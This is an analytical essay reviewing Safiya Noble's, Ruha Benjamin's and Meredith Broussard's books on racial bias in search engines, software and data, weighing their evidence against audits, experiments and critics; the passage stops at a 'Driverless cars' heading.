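Noble's gravest example is Dylann Roof, a white supremacist who killed nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. Roof had written in a manifesto that he became interested in race after a neighborhood watch volunteer in Florida shot and killed Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager. According to an essay by Noble, Roof typed "black on White crime" into Google and claimed that the results confirmed his suspicions.

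Most violent crime in the United States takes place between people of the same race. A search for crime statistics would be a better way to learn about that. Noble explains in Colorlines' *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results* that Roof's phrase tends to appear on white supremacist and neo-Nazi sites, so a search engine that matches words will find them. The phrase "black girls" led to porn in much the same way.

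Noble's account of the mechanism is convincing, but the case is poor evidence that Google helped cause the murders. Nobody has a record of the page that Roof saw, and he had an obvious reason to pose as an innocent researcher when he explained himself. He may also have picked up the search phrase from people who already held the beliefs it led him to.

### Why Noble wants search to be a public resource

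Noble's case for public control begins with how much people trust search engines. In a 2012 Pew survey that she cites, 73 percent of users said that most or all of the information they found was accurate and trustworthy, and 66 percent called search engines a fair and unbiased source. In Noble's view, Google is an advertising company that the public mistakes for a library. People have some reason to trust a library, because a librarian selects the books and can explain the choice. If popularity decides the ranking, Black Americans, roughly an eighth of the population, are too few to outweigh everyone else's influence on the results of searches that name them.

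Google used to respond to complaints about its search results by saying that computers, not people, determined them. In 2004 Jewish organizations complained that a search for "Jew" returned antisemitic and Holocaust-denying sites. Google posted an explanation and advised people to search for "Jewish people" instead. Two Harvard researchers had found in 2002 that the company was already removing neo-Nazi sites from its results in France and Germany, where the law required it. Noble rightly concludes that Google could intervene when it had to.

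Noble wants the government to break up and regulate the big technology companies and to fund public alternatives to commercial search. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but a year later he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. It is hard to see how a breakup would have helped Noble's stepdaughter, because a smaller company that ranked pages by links and clicks would still be ranking the same web, using clicks from the same majority.

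Public institutions have a poor record here too. Noble describes how the Library of Congress's subject headings misrepresented women, Black people and Jews. But the library publishes its headings, so librarians could see exactly what they were objecting to. This seems to me the most persuasive part of her case, because it depends on openness and not on public officials being less prejudiced than engineers.

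### Can a screenshot reveal an algorithm?

The most careful criticism of the book came from Ryan Burns, a geographer at the University of Calgary who shares its politics. In *Book Review Symposium*, a 2019 exchange in the geography journal *Antipode*, he agreed that search should become a public resource but doubted that Noble's method could support her claims. He pointed out that readers never see an algorithm, only screenshots of what one produced. Google often runs several versions at once, and each has many parts, so a screenshot can't show which part put a porn site first.

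He also wondered how much of each result came from Google's data about the person searching. Noble has a fairly good answer. Her own computer was full of Black feminist books and videos, and her search still returned porn. Her students used to repeat the search in class. In her 2012 article for *Bitch* magazine, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, she describes them checking that they had logged out of Gmail in case somebody's browsing history was affecting the results. They got the same kind of page.

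Burns's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that the web was racist before Google indexed it, and that software that looks for words that occur together will find that racism. In *Author's reply*, Noble answered that search engines create reality as well as reflect it. She said Google shows people "a slice, a racist and sexist slice" of the web, which she identified as the pornography industry's view of the world. She also argued that a society's racism does not justify reproducing and amplifying it.

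Events in 2012 support Noble by showing that Google had a choice about which pages to rank highly for "black girls". Google pushed pornography down the results soon after her article appeared. The web cannot have changed that much in so short a time, so other pages about Black girls must have been available all along. This doesn't explain why Google had ranked them so low, and Burns may well be right that links and wording account for most of it.

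Noble defended her method by comparing it with the study of film and music. A critic can interpret a Beyoncé video without knowing how the cameras work, and she thought that a page of search results deserved the same kind of close reading. A reader can see that the 2011 page was degrading, and explain how it drew on much older stereotypes of Black women, without seeing Google's code. But close reading of a few searches can't show why Google returned those results or how common such results were. Noble partly concedes this in her reply, where she says that she cut detailed chapters on method when she turned her dissertation into a book, and that another researcher could have counted instead.

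### The historian who tested the blurb

In early February 2018, about two weeks before *Algorithms of Oppression* came out, Noble tweeted a link to its Amazon page. In the blurb, the publisher invited readers to Google "black girls" and predicted that they would find "Big Booty" and other explicit terms, while a search for "white girls" would give radically different results. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the History Center of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), tried the search.

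*In Search of Black and White*, a column by Ferguson that is sympathetic to Magoun, lists what Magoun found. The first page of results for "black girls" had a group that teaches girls to program, a dance compilation, a video of a fight, two news articles about the troubles of Black girls and the organization Black Girls Rock! The page for "white girls" was all about a 2016 film called *White Girl*. Magoun tweeted from the center's account that the searches "don't quite match thesis." Noble replied that she had written the book over several years, that results change, and that her thesis did not depend on two searches. She also asked whether Magoun had read the book, which he had not.

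Other academics called him a sexist and a racist, and some wanted him fired. He apologized, and Noble accepted. The IEEE then deleted the whole exchange, including the apology, and said all the tweets had been unauthorized. Noble told Gizmodo (2018) that the deletion made it look as if nothing had happened.

Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2018) described the tweets as denying the book's argument and evidence without reading it. Ferguson thought Magoun had just done a casual test of a claim that Noble herself had passed on. Ferguson has the stronger case on the blurb, which was in the present tense and out of date. But Magoun wrote "thesis," and he had confirmed what Noble already says in the book's introduction, that a search for "black girls" no longer returned nearly as much pornography as in 2011.

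A search in 2018 could not have shown whether Noble was right about 2011, because Google keeps no public archive of old results and a page of results is lost unless somebody saves it. Noble's own accounts also conflict. She dates the search with the children nearby to the fall of 2010 in the introduction and to the spring of 2011 in the first chapter. In the introduction, she says that pornography had lost its place at the top by August 2012, but Noble (2012), in *Missed Connections*, a note on her website, was already thanking Google for the change on April 15. She mentions an update called Panda, which Google had first released in February 2011, months before her screenshot. A later revision of Panda could have been responsible, but nobody outside Google can say whether it was.

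The slips show how little evidence of search results remains once the page has changed, but they don't cast doubt on the screenshot, which is dated and corroborated by her students' searches. Publicity can also alter the results. After a talk by Noble, a student searched for "three white teenagers" and reported in the Reed College Quest article *Algorithms of Oppression* that Google Images now returned mostly screenshots of the old controversy.

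### What Google changed, and when

The 2012 fix was narrow. In 2013 the first result for "black girls" was a site that was not pornographic but relied on stereotypes of Black women, and Noble found that results for Asian and Latina girls were still heavily sexualized. Google began to block explicit ads in 2014. After Ali's video in 2016, one of his followers noticed that the results for "three white teenagers" now included a picture of a white teenager in trouble with the law.

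In August 2019, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Algorithm Tweaked To Show Less Porn* (2019) reported that Google had changed the results for searches such as "lesbian" and "teen." A Google executive explained that if a word had a reasonable non-pornographic meaning, the company now favored that meaning. The actress Natalie Morales had searched for "Latina teen" that same year and found only porn. Reuters' *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* (2022) reports that Google said it had cut explicit results by 30 percent over the previous year for searches involving ethnicity, gender and sexual preference. That was ten years after Google had dealt with the results for "black girls," and a 30 percent cut could still leave a lot of porn.

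Google's *Automated systems built for protection* now says its ranking limits explicit results for people who aren't looking for them, even when the optional filter is off. Noble asked for something close to this in 2012, when she wrote that she didn't mind if people who searched for porn got porn.

### Arrest ads and keyword suggestions

Researchers have since tested Google with more searches than Noble used. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, published a study of 2,184 names she searched for on two websites that carried Google's ads. Companies that sell background checks had placed ads on searches for people's names, some with neutral wording and some with a question about whether the person had been arrested. On the site with more ads, a name that parents give mostly to Black babies was 25 percent more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest. These ads appeared whether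 or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

Google replied that advertisers choose their own keywords, and one of the advertisers said it had no technology for connecting a name with a race. Both statements could be true if, as Sweeney suggested, Google's system learned the pattern from clicks. When an advertiser supplies several versions of an ad, the system gradually favors the version people click on most, and people may have clicked on ads containing the word "arrested" more often when they appeared beside a Black-sounding name. Sweeney didn't have the data to test this. The harm is easier to see than in Noble's cases, because an employer who looks up an applicant might see the ad and wrongly conclude that the applicant had been arrested.

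In 2020, The Markup investigated Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers. The reporters entered "Black girls" and got 435 suggestions. Google's filter flagged 203 of them, or 47 percent, as "adult ideas," and many of the other 232 would also have led to porn. "Latina girls," "Asian girls" and the equivalent searches for boys also returned mostly pornographic suggestions, while "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

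A company trying to sell books to Black girls would have found little help in the tool. Google said that its filter had failed and soon blocked suggestions for all such combinations, but it never explained the blank results for white children. Those blanks suggest that the tool did not simply reflect what was on the web, since plenty of porn uses the words "white girls" and some of it should have appeared. The most likely explanation is that somebody had already blocked the terms for white children and not the others, though The Markup could not confirm that.

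### Audits of sexualized results

The largest test of Noble's main claim is an audit, a structured check of how a system treats different groups. In *Foreign beauties want to meet you*, Urman and Makhortykh (2022) combined 242 nationalities, ethnicities and religions with seven words such as "women," "men" and "girls" to make 1,694 searches. On each of nine days in July and August 2020, their software ran every search from two computers, one appearing to be in Washington and the other in Dublin, and saved the first page of results. The software had no browsing history, which largely removes Burns's worry about personal data.

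More than 80 percent of the searches that regularly attracted ads were about women or girls, and over 90 percent of the ads were for dating or "mail-order bride" sites. "Ukrainian females" drew about seven ads per search. Even "Ukrainian males" brought up an ad promising seven Ukrainian women for every man. Most of the searches with the most ads were less popular than randomly chosen searches that had no ads, so advertisers weren't just following demand.

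The findings on ordinary results are less clear. Urman and Makhortykh measured how closely words such as "sexy" and "gorgeous" were associated with each group in the text of the results. Most of these words were associated with women, but "porn" and "erotic" were associated with men. They conclude that Google sexualized women from poorer countries most. In the Irish data, however, "Luxembourger" had the most sexualized associations of any group, followed by "Dutch" and "Scandinavian," which makes me doubt that they measured what they intended to. "Black" had comparatively few such associations, and the results for "black girls" had improved since Noble's searches.

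They also tested whether advertising affects the ordinary results, as Noble had claimed without proof. In the American data, advertisers' sites made up 2.9 percent of ordinary links on searches that attracted ads and 2.3 percent on other searches. The Irish figures were 0.06 and 0.05 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Even the American gap has an innocent explanation, since a dating site that pays for ads on "Ukrainian women" will probably also pay someone to optimize its pages for those words. The audit could not identify the cause of any of these patterns, so Burns's first objection applies to it too.

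### Does search change what people believe?

*The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation* (2026), by Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova, comes closest to testing whether search shapes reality or reflects it. In August 2023, they searched Google Images for members of 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. They typed the name of the chamber and "person" to avoid words that imply a gender, and used software to classify the faces.

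On average, Google's pictures of legislatures reflected women's share of seats fairly accurately. Women made up 29 percent of the people pictured for lower chambers and 28 percent for upper ones, slightly more than their 26.7 percent share of seats worldwide. Google showed significantly too few women in 20 cases, including the US Senate, and too many in 21. A second round in 2024 used 152,098 images from 11 countries and also found that chambers with more women had more women in their pictures.

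Rohrbach and colleagues could say so because anyone can count the women in a parliament. There is no equivalent count for judging the results of a search for "black girls." Google could try to reflect the pages that use the phrase, what people who type it want, or the lives of the girls it describes, and these would produce very different results. Burns was thinking of the pages, while Noble cares most about the girls' lives.

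To test the effect on viewers, the researchers then showed 607 people in the United States and Britain a mock page of Google image results for politicians. The page had either equal numbers of men and women or about nine men to each woman. After at least 20 seconds, viewers estimated women's share of seats in their own country's lower house. On average, those who saw the balanced page were almost exactly right, while those who saw the male-dominated page guessed about 11 percentage points too low. An experiment with 781 Americans found a similar effect for nonwhite politicians. People who gave lower estimates also tended to think that such candidates had less chance of winning.

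This is better evidence for Noble's claim than anything in her book, but the mock pages were far more lopsided than the real ones. The researchers also asked their questions right after showing the pictures, so some people may have treated the page as a clue to the answer. The researchers did not check what participants believed a week later.

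## Benjamin on discrimination built into technology that claims to be neutral

While Noble's evidence comes mostly from one company, Benjamin draws on soap dispensers, school photographs, beauty contests and jails, which she thinks have something in common. In *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to *Race After Technology*, she gives that name to new technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but that people promote and see as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of the past. The reputation for fairness matters as much as the unequal result, because a tenant rejected over a score may not know whom to blame, as they would if the landlord had put up a "whites only" sign.

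The name Jim Crow, from a character in an 1832 minstrel show, came to stand for the laws that segregated the American South. In *The New Jim Crow* (2010), the lawyer Michelle Alexander argued that mass imprisonment had created a new racial caste system. The law no longer let anyone openly deny Black people jobs, housing or the vote, but it did allow these to be denied to people with criminal records, which the courts had given to a huge number of Black men. Benjamin takes up Alexander's account of the shift from open discrimination to rules that never mention race, and extends it to software, where a risk score can have the same effect as a criminal record.

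One of Benjamin's clearest examples involves no software. Some Republican-controlled states wanted to require people to work in return for Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor, but would exempt areas with high unemployment. Poor rural white people would often be exempt, but poor Black people in cities often would not, because wealthy suburbs nearby lowered the local unemployment rate.

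Unlike Alexander, Benjamin thinks a system can openly sort people by race and still seem progressive. For example, Diversity, Inc. sells marketing software that distinguishes more than 150 ethnicities, and its customers can see this as celebrating difference.

Benjamin divides her cases into four forms: engineered inequity, default discrimination, coded exposure and technological benevolence. They range from designs that deliberately reinforce a hierarchy to products that are meant to reduce bias but make it worse. The boundaries between the forms are loose, and she admits she is more interested in connections than in comparisons.

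### A beauty contest judged by software

In 2016 a company called Youth Laboratories ran what it advertised as the first international beauty contest judged by artificial intelligence. Contestants downloaded an app and took a selfie without makeup, glasses or a beard. The software, trained on photographs that people had labeled, scored the entries on wrinkles, symmetry, skin color and other features. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries entered. Benjamin (2019), in *Engineered Inequity*, reports that 38 of the 44 winners were white and only one finalist had visibly dark skin.

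The contest's organizers expressed dismay that "the robots did not like people with dark skin." Benjamin thinks they should have expected this result, because such software copies the preferences in the examples it learns from. She also takes the contest seriously because the team behind it hoped to judge people's health from their faces. If software has learned that pale skin is beautiful, a later version might treat dark skin as a sign of illness.

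Benjamin doesn't say how many of the entrants were white, which makes the result hard to judge. A random draw would almost never produce 38 white winners out of 44 if half the entrants were white, but it would produce at least that many about 5 percent of the time if three-quarters were. However, Alex Zhavoronkov, the contest's chief science officer, told the *Guardian* that the training data had included too few people from minorities, which supports her explanation.

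It also makes the contest a poor example of engineered inequity, which she defines as design that explicitly works to amplify hierarchies. The organizers neglected dark-skinned people but did not set out to rank them last. That sounds more like her second form, default discrimination, which occurs when designers ignore the social divisions around them.

### Malcolm Ten Boulevard

In November 2013, Allison Bland was driving through Brooklyn when Google Maps directed her to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard." The software had read the X in Malcolm X's name as a Roman numeral. Bland tweeted that this was how she knew no Black engineers worked on Google Maps. Benjamin (2019), in *Default Discrimination*, points out that getting a computer to read X as ten had been a hard-won success for the engineers, who had thought of Roman numerals but not of Malcolm X's name.

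Benjamin argues that glitches, which most people regard as passing faults in a system that otherwise works, are evidence of how the system normally works, because they show what its makers thought worth checking. Her argument is most convincing for a hotel soap dispenser that, in a widely shared video, worked for a white man's hand but not for a Black man's. The sensor detects near-infrared light reflected from a hand, and darker skin absorbs more of that light. This explains why the dispenser failed but not how it got through testing, which was probably because nobody with dark skin had tried it.

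The street name is weaker evidence. Google Maps pronounces an enormous number of names, and any team would get some wrong, so one mistake reveals little about the company's priorities.

Another of Benjamin's examples suggests that investigation is also needed. In 2014 a recording of racist remarks by Donald Sterling, the owner of basketball's Los Angeles Clippers, caused a national scandal. The Justice Department had earlier sued him for refusing to rent apartments to Black and Latino tenants, and during that case a local chapter of the NAACP, the country's best-known civil rights organization, had given him an award. The remarks did point to a deeper pattern, but people could be sure of that only because investigators had already documented it.

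### Film made for white skin

From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak supplied photo labs with "Shirley cards," pictures of a white woman that technicians used as a standard for skin color. People with darker skin often came out underexposed. A photographer could add light for a Black child alone, but that didn't work when a white child was in the same picture. After schools desegregated, yearbook photographs showed Black and white children side by side, and Black parents complained that their children's features were blurred.

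Benjamin (2019) writes in *Coded Exposure* that the industry did not fully take notice until makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that film failed to show the different browns of their products. Competition with Fuji in Asia added to the pressure, and by 1996 Kodak had a multiracial card.

The Kodak case is Benjamin's most persuasive historical example, because the improvement shows that physics had not been the main obstacle. It is also awkward for her suspicion of technical fixes, since Kodak changed its product for commercial reasons, without any wider reckoning with racism, and Black families still got better photographs.

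But Black people do not always benefit from cameras that photograph them better. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, which helped it capture dark skin, and South Africa used it to make the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go. Two Black employees, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, led a campaign against Polaroid's business there, and the company pulled out after seven years. Benjamin calls this form of discrimination "coded exposure" because "exposure" can refer to both a photographic setting and a danger. Facial recognition can likewise fail to recognize Black people or help the police follow them.

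### Ankle monitors as a reform

Benjamin's fourth form, technological benevolence, covers products presented as correcting an injustice, such as electronic ankle monitors. As more Americans came to think the country imprisoned too many people, officials began offering release on a monitor as a humane alternative. The Appeal, a news site about criminal justice, put the number of people on monitors at 55,000 in 2005 and more than 250,000 in 2019. A monitor reports its wearer's location, and a wearer who breaks the rules, for example by coming home late, can be sent back to jail.

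Benjamin (2019) notes in *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* that private prison companies have moved into electronic monitoring. The main supplier in California called its programs "self-funding," and Logic, a technology magazine, explained that when a child wore the monitor, the family paid. In at least one county, the company decided who could afford to pay.

Benjamin accepts that monitoring is arguably better than jail for the person being monitored. Weisburd, in *Carceral Surveillance and the Dangers of "Better-than-Incarceration" Reasoning*, also thinks this defense of monitoring is sometimes appropriate, but says that people often use faulty reasoning to make it. The defense holds only for people who would otherwise be in jail, and a county has a financial reason to monitor others too.

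Promise, a startup backed by the rapper Jay-Z, offered to use an app and GPS to track people awaiting trial. Benjamin reports that it could charge $17 a day per person, while a county might spend up to $200 a day to jail someone. At those prices, tracking 100 people would cost $1,700 a day, and the county would save money even if only nine of them would otherwise have been in jail and the other 91 free.

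Some of the best evidence for electronic monitoring comes from Argentina. The economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky reported in 2013 that people whom judges released on monitors were much less likely to be rearrested than similar people sent to prison. But the study compared monitoring with prison, so it doesn't support monitoring people who would otherwise have gone home, which is Benjamin's main worry.

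### Why good intentions and diverse staff are not enough

In 2015 Google's photo software labeled two Black friends as gorillas. The linguist John McWhorter wrote in *Time* that nobody at Google had "giggled while intentionally programming" it to do so, and that machines could not be racist because they had neither brains nor intentions. Benjamin replies that courtrooms and banks do not have brains either, yet their rules often produce racist outcomes. An insurance adjuster who looks up a credit score may be indifferent to race, but the score still reflects the effects of government housing policies that concentrated wealth in white families.

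McWhorter and Benjamin disagree partly because he uses "racist" for an attitude and she uses it for what a system does. Intention still matters in her account. She argues that people who see a discriminatory effect, even one nobody intended, and have the power to change the design perpetuate racism if they choose not to. Disparate impact law allows a business justification for unequal results, but Benjamin doesn't say what would justify keeping a system that produces them.

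Benjamin bases her doubts about diverse staff on what companies reward. *The New Jim Code* describes an Apple employee who was helping to teach Siri several dialects of English. When he asked his boss about African American English, his boss said that Apple's products were "for the premium market." Jason Mars, a Black computer scientist with his own company, considered giving his app a Black man's voice but worried about creating friction with customers. "First we need to sell products," he said. If a company's founder feels he can't make that choice, a junior engineer probably can't either.

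This puts Benjamin at odds with Bland, who assumed that a Black engineer would have caught the mistake about Malcolm X. It also puts her at odds with Edna Bonhomme, whose review for *Radical Philosophy*, *Discriminatory data* (2020), is largely favorable. Bonhomme questions how far technology can or does "codify beauty," and ends by hoping that the groups Benjamin lists will bring more Black people into the tech industry and help to design "an unbiased digital space." Benjamin would probably welcome the hiring but not expect it to make digital space unbiased.

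### Appolition and other abolitionist tools

Benjamin borrows the word "abolitionist" from the movement to abolish prisons, which took it from the campaign against slavery. Her abolitionist tools include independent audits with legal force, protests by tech workers and watching the police in return. Of her examples, she describes Appolition most fully.

In July 2017 Kortney Ziegler, a Black trans developer, tweeted an idea for an app that would turn people's spare change into bail money for Black people in jail. He and Tiffany Mikell built the app, Appolition, and launched it that November. They had hoped for 600 users but got 8,000, many of them white people who regarded their donations as a form of reparation. By the time Benjamin finished the book, Appolition had raised $230,000, and the local groups that received the money had bailed out more than 65 people.

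That is roughly $3,500 each, and the money could be reused, because courts return bail when a case is over. But American jails held about 700,000 people on an average day, so Appolition had freed fewer than one in 10,000 of that number. A bail fund also leaves the bail system in place.

Both Appolition and Promise used an app to get people out of jail before trial. Benjamin approves of Appolition because it gave people money and left them alone, but not of Promise, because it worked with law enforcement and could make it easier to send people back to jail. This difference lies in who pays and who is watching, so it would not be visible in either app's code. Promise now runs payment plans for utility bills and debts to public agencies instead.

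Reviewers have found this part of the book thin. In *Race After Technology book review*, Graeff gave the book five stars but observed that the toolkit relies heavily on other people's frameworks. Longworth defended the shortage of concrete suggestions, arguing that the New Jim Code keeps changing and any solution will have to change with it. That is a fair reason not to offer one universal remedy, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide this year whether to buy a risk-scoring tool.

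### What a collection of cases can show

Benjamin gathered cases from journalism, history, scholarship, television and her own life rather than running an experiment or analyzing a database. Longworth calls this arguing through repeated example and considers it highly effective. In her AAIHS review, *Race After Technology*, the linguist Kendra Calhoun also treats the variety of sources as a strength.

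Individual cases are enough to support some of Benjamin's claims. One well-documented case shows that people can build a discriminatory system without meaning to. Several cases from different decades show that the problem predates machine learning and is not confined to one industry. The cases may be most valuable for suggesting where to look next.

News stories about biased technology can't show how common the problem is, because they mostly cover failures. A soap dispenser that works for everyone doesn't get into the news. Benjamin argues that people should be on the alert whenever they hear technology praised, not that every prediction has racist effects. But she also argues that technical fixes often speed up and deepen discrimination, and supporting that claim requires a comparison with whatever came before.

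Benjamin's introduction gives only part of the evidence needed to compare software with human employers. She cites an experiment in which job applicants with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. She also cites a Princeton study in which a language program associated the white-sounding names with pleasant words. The second result shows that the program had picked up the prejudice. To test whether such software makes hiring worse, researchers would have to give it and employers the same résumés.

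Benjamin's reliance on secondhand cases also led her to repeat a mistake. She describes a Chinese "citizen score" that would become compulsory in 2020 and affect everyone's opportunities. This account was common at the time, but Vincent Brussee, who studied the system at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, explained in 2022 that no such national score existed.

Benjamin also writes about an audit of California's gang database, which listed babies under the age of one, some of them as self-described gang members. The only explanation she had heard was some combination of zip codes and racially coded names. Mistyped dates of birth seem much more likely. The audit is still damning, because it means nobody was checking records that could get people followed by the police, and 87 percent of the people in the database were Black or Latino.

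Calhoun's review opens with a case in which an anecdote led to better evidence. In February 2020 Britain's online passport service rejected a Black woman's photograph because her closed mouth appeared to be open. That October, BBC News tested the service with more than 1,000 photographs of politicians. The service found fault with 22 percent of the pictures of dark-skinned women and 14 percent of those of light-skinned women. The anecdote had identified a real bias, but the test also showed that the service accepted most dark-skinned women's photographs, which nobody could have learned from the anecdote alone. A study of a hospital algorithm gave Benjamin's thesis similar support a few months after her book came out.

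### The dispute over the Jim Crow analogy

Benjamin's title builds on Alexander's analogy, which James Forman Jr., a Yale law professor and former public defender, criticized in a 2012 article in the *New York University Law Review*. Forman agreed that the system is unjust and that the analogy has drawn attention to it, but he argued that it gives a distorted view of mass imprisonment.

Forman first complains that Alexander's account leaves out what Black Americans wanted. Crime rose steeply from the 1960s, and many Black voters and officials supported tougher sentences, including in Washington, a majority-Black city with Black leaders. He also argues that Alexander concentrates on drug offenses, when about half of state prisoners were serving time for violent crimes.

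Forman also objects that the analogy obscures class differences. The old Jim Crow humiliated Black doctors and Black laborers alike. But among Black men born in the late 1960s, according to an estimate he cites, high school dropouts had a 59 percent chance of going to prison, compared with 5 percent for those who had been to college. He adds that the analogy overlooks the many white and Latino prisoners and weakens the memory of what the original Jim Crow was like.

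Alexander had anticipated some of this in her book's passage on the limits of the analogy. She argued that Black people who supported harsh policies had to choose between more crime and more prisons, when they would also have liked better schools and jobs. Forman's later history of Washington, *Locking Up Our Own* (2017), largely supports this argument, because the city's leaders had asked for all of these things and mostly got the police.

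The objection about class is strongest against Benjamin. The hypothetical lender described earlier approved some Black applicants and rejected some white ones, which a caste system would not have done. Scores built on savings, credit or employment hurt poor people of every race, and they hurt Black people more often because a larger share of them are poor. That is closer to O'Neil's account than to Jim Crow. Benjamin concedes in *The New Jim Code* that such technologies don't harm only Black people, but answers that harmful methods tend to reach Black people first and then spread, so ignoring race is "poor planning" even for everyone else.

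In *Default Discrimination*, Benjamin argues that a crime forecast is unjust even if it matches the recorded crime rate, because that rate depends on where the police choose to look. The argument is strong for drug arrests but much weaker for murder, which the police usually hear about wherever they patrol. Black Americans were about 13 percent of the population in 2019 and more than half of the murder victims, so selective policing can't account for the whole racial difference in recorded murders.

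### From harmful devices to imagination

Benjamin's later books are less about machines. *Viral Justice* (2022), which she wrote during the pandemic, is about how small acts of fairness might spread like a virus from person to person. In *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024), she argues that most people have to live in a world that a powerful few imagined, and that they need practice imagining different ones.

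In October 2024, Benjamin returned to artificial intelligence in an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, "The New Artificial Intelligentsia." She criticized wealthy technologists who present themselves as guardians of humanity's distant future, and compared their thinking to eugenics. Much as she did with ankle monitors, a smaller-scale example of technological benevolence, she objected that the people who promise to save everyone else have not asked them what they want.

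## Broussard on the belief that computers are always the better tool

Broussard usually starts by asking whether the computer can do the job, a simpler question than Benjamin's. In *Artificial Unintelligence* she coined the word "technochauvinism" for the belief that technology is always the best solution. In a later getAbstract interview, *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, she calls it a kind of bias and recommends choosing the right tool for the task, which is sometimes "absolutely a computer."

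One such task was searching campaign finance records. Doughty's (2020) review of the book describes a program Broussard wrote that found that Donald Trump's first presidential campaign had spent $1,481,842 on hats. Campaigns must report their spending by law, so the data was available.

Broussard blames technochauvinism partly on the tech industry's culture. Heath (2021), in another review titled *Artificial Unintelligence*, reports Broussard's argument that technologists welcome praise for new products and shun critics, so designers hear little about what might go wrong. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, admired the book but thought it blamed Silicon Valley for too much, including the national opioid crisis.

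### Narrow and general AI

Broussard thinks people expect too much of computers because "artificial intelligence" has two meanings. General AI is the science-fiction machine that thinks and feels like a person. Narrow AI is software that does a limited task, usually by finding patterns in data. Heath explains that the phrase "machine learning" adds to the confusion because people think of a child learning, while programmers mean something closer to fitting the loan model.

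Aggarwal illustrates the limits of narrow AI with a Google translation from Italian that included the phrase "dead bathroom." A person would guess that the bathroom was out of order. The software had matched patterns between the two languages and had no knowledge of bathrooms to draw on.

Broussard also wanted readers to notice the human work behind such systems. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, learned from millions of moves by human players, and she argued that such programs would be impossible without that work. She was right about AlphaGo but not about Go programs in general. In October 2017, six months before her book came out, DeepMind described a successor that had learned only by playing against itself and had beaten the earlier program 100 games to none.

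### The missing schoolbooks in Philadelphia

Broussard's best example of technochauvinism is a project of her own. Broussard (2014) wrote in *The Atlantic* about helping her son with a first-grade worksheet on natural resources. She suggested oil, gas and coal, but he told her they didn't count because they weren't on the teacher's list. He would soon be taking Pennsylvania's standardized tests, so she and a team of developers designed AI software to look for a way to beat them.

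After six months, Broussard found that the way to beat the test was to read the textbook. The companies that write the tests also publish the textbooks. One question asked third graders to write an even number with three digits and explain how they got it. A child who gave a correct number but not the expected explanation, which was in the textbook *Everyday Math*, got one point out of two.

She then tried to find out which Philadelphia schools lacked the books. The district didn't know which curriculum each school used, but it had an inventory database, so she wrote a program to compare the number of books with the number of pupils. The average school had 27 percent of the books in the recommended curriculum. At least ten schools had none, according to their own records.

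The records were also wrong. The database listed no copies of a calculus book at one high school, where Broussard and a teacher found 24 new ones in a box in a locked office. The official who was supposed to check that schools had enough books didn't use the database, but copied principals' answers from a tick-box form into a spreadsheet. Budget cuts had removed many of the staff who might have counted the books. Broussard called this a data problem "which is actually a people problem."

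The schools also had too little money for books. An eighth-grade reading textbook cost $114.75, while middle schools got $30.30 per pupil for books in all subjects, and nothing the following year. Broussard estimated that filling the gaps would cost $68 million.

Software was still useful. Broussard's program revealed the shortage, and she wrote that nobody could keep track of millions of books without technology and enough people to use it. A better database might have helped get the calculus books to a class that needed them, but it would not have provided the money for the rest.

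Broussard's evidence that the missing books caused low test scores is weaker. At Tilden Middle School, 117 eighth graders shared 42 copies of their reading textbook, and their average reading score was 29.4 percent, compared with 57.9 percent across the district. But having books for 36 percent of pupils seems no worse than the typical Philadelphia school, so something else probably explains most of the gap. According to The Philadelphia Citizen, Broussard cautioned that the right textbooks would not magically raise scores.

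Better evidence comes from California, where a legal settlement gave low-scoring schools $96.90 per pupil for textbooks. In a 2016 study, the economist Kristian Holden compared schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. He found that the money raised scores in elementary schools but had no clear effect in middle or high schools.

In 2013 Los Angeles began a much more expensive program, spending $1.3 billion to give every pupil an iPad with lessons from the textbook company Pearson. The superintendent suspended the contract a year later. In a comparison that Doughty quotes, Broussard says books are cheap, durable and reusable, while tablets need maintenance contracts, frequent replacement and training for teachers.

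### Predicting who survived the *Titanic*

Broussard also trained a program to predict which passengers survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, a common exercise for beginners in machine learning. The standard training file lists 891 passengers, and a rule that uses only their sex predicts survival surprisingly well.

| | Survived | Died | Rule predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
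| 314 women and girls | 233 | 81 | Survival | 233 |
| 577 men and boys | 109 | 468 | Death | 468 |
| All 891 | 342 | 549 | | 701 |

The rule is right for 701 people, or 78.7 percent. Predicting that everyone died would be right for 61.6 percent. Models that add age, fare and ticket class are usually only a few percentage points more accurate than the rule.

Broussard argues that this accuracy does not explain why people died. The ship had lifeboat places for only about half the people on board, and the officers gave priority to women and children, but the rule includes neither fact.

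Accuracy also doesn't settle whether a particular use of the model is fair. Suppose an insurer used the passenger list to price life insurance. In the same file, 3 of the 94 women in first class died, compared with 72 of the 144 in third class. A premium based on those risks would be almost 16 times as high for a woman in third class. The prices would match the data, but poorer passengers would pay extra for a danger that came partly from where the shipping company had put their cabins.

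An insurer can reasonably predict claims without explaining them if the next ship is like the last one, but if it doesn't know the cause of a pattern, it can't tell when the pattern will stop. In a 2012 study of 18 shipwrecks, the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson found that women were generally less likely than men to survive. An insurer that had based its prices on the *Titanic* would have undercharged women on many other ships.

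It can be illegal for an insurer to use an accurate prediction to set prices. In 2011 the European Union's highest court ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, although sex helps to predict claims.

### Driverless cars

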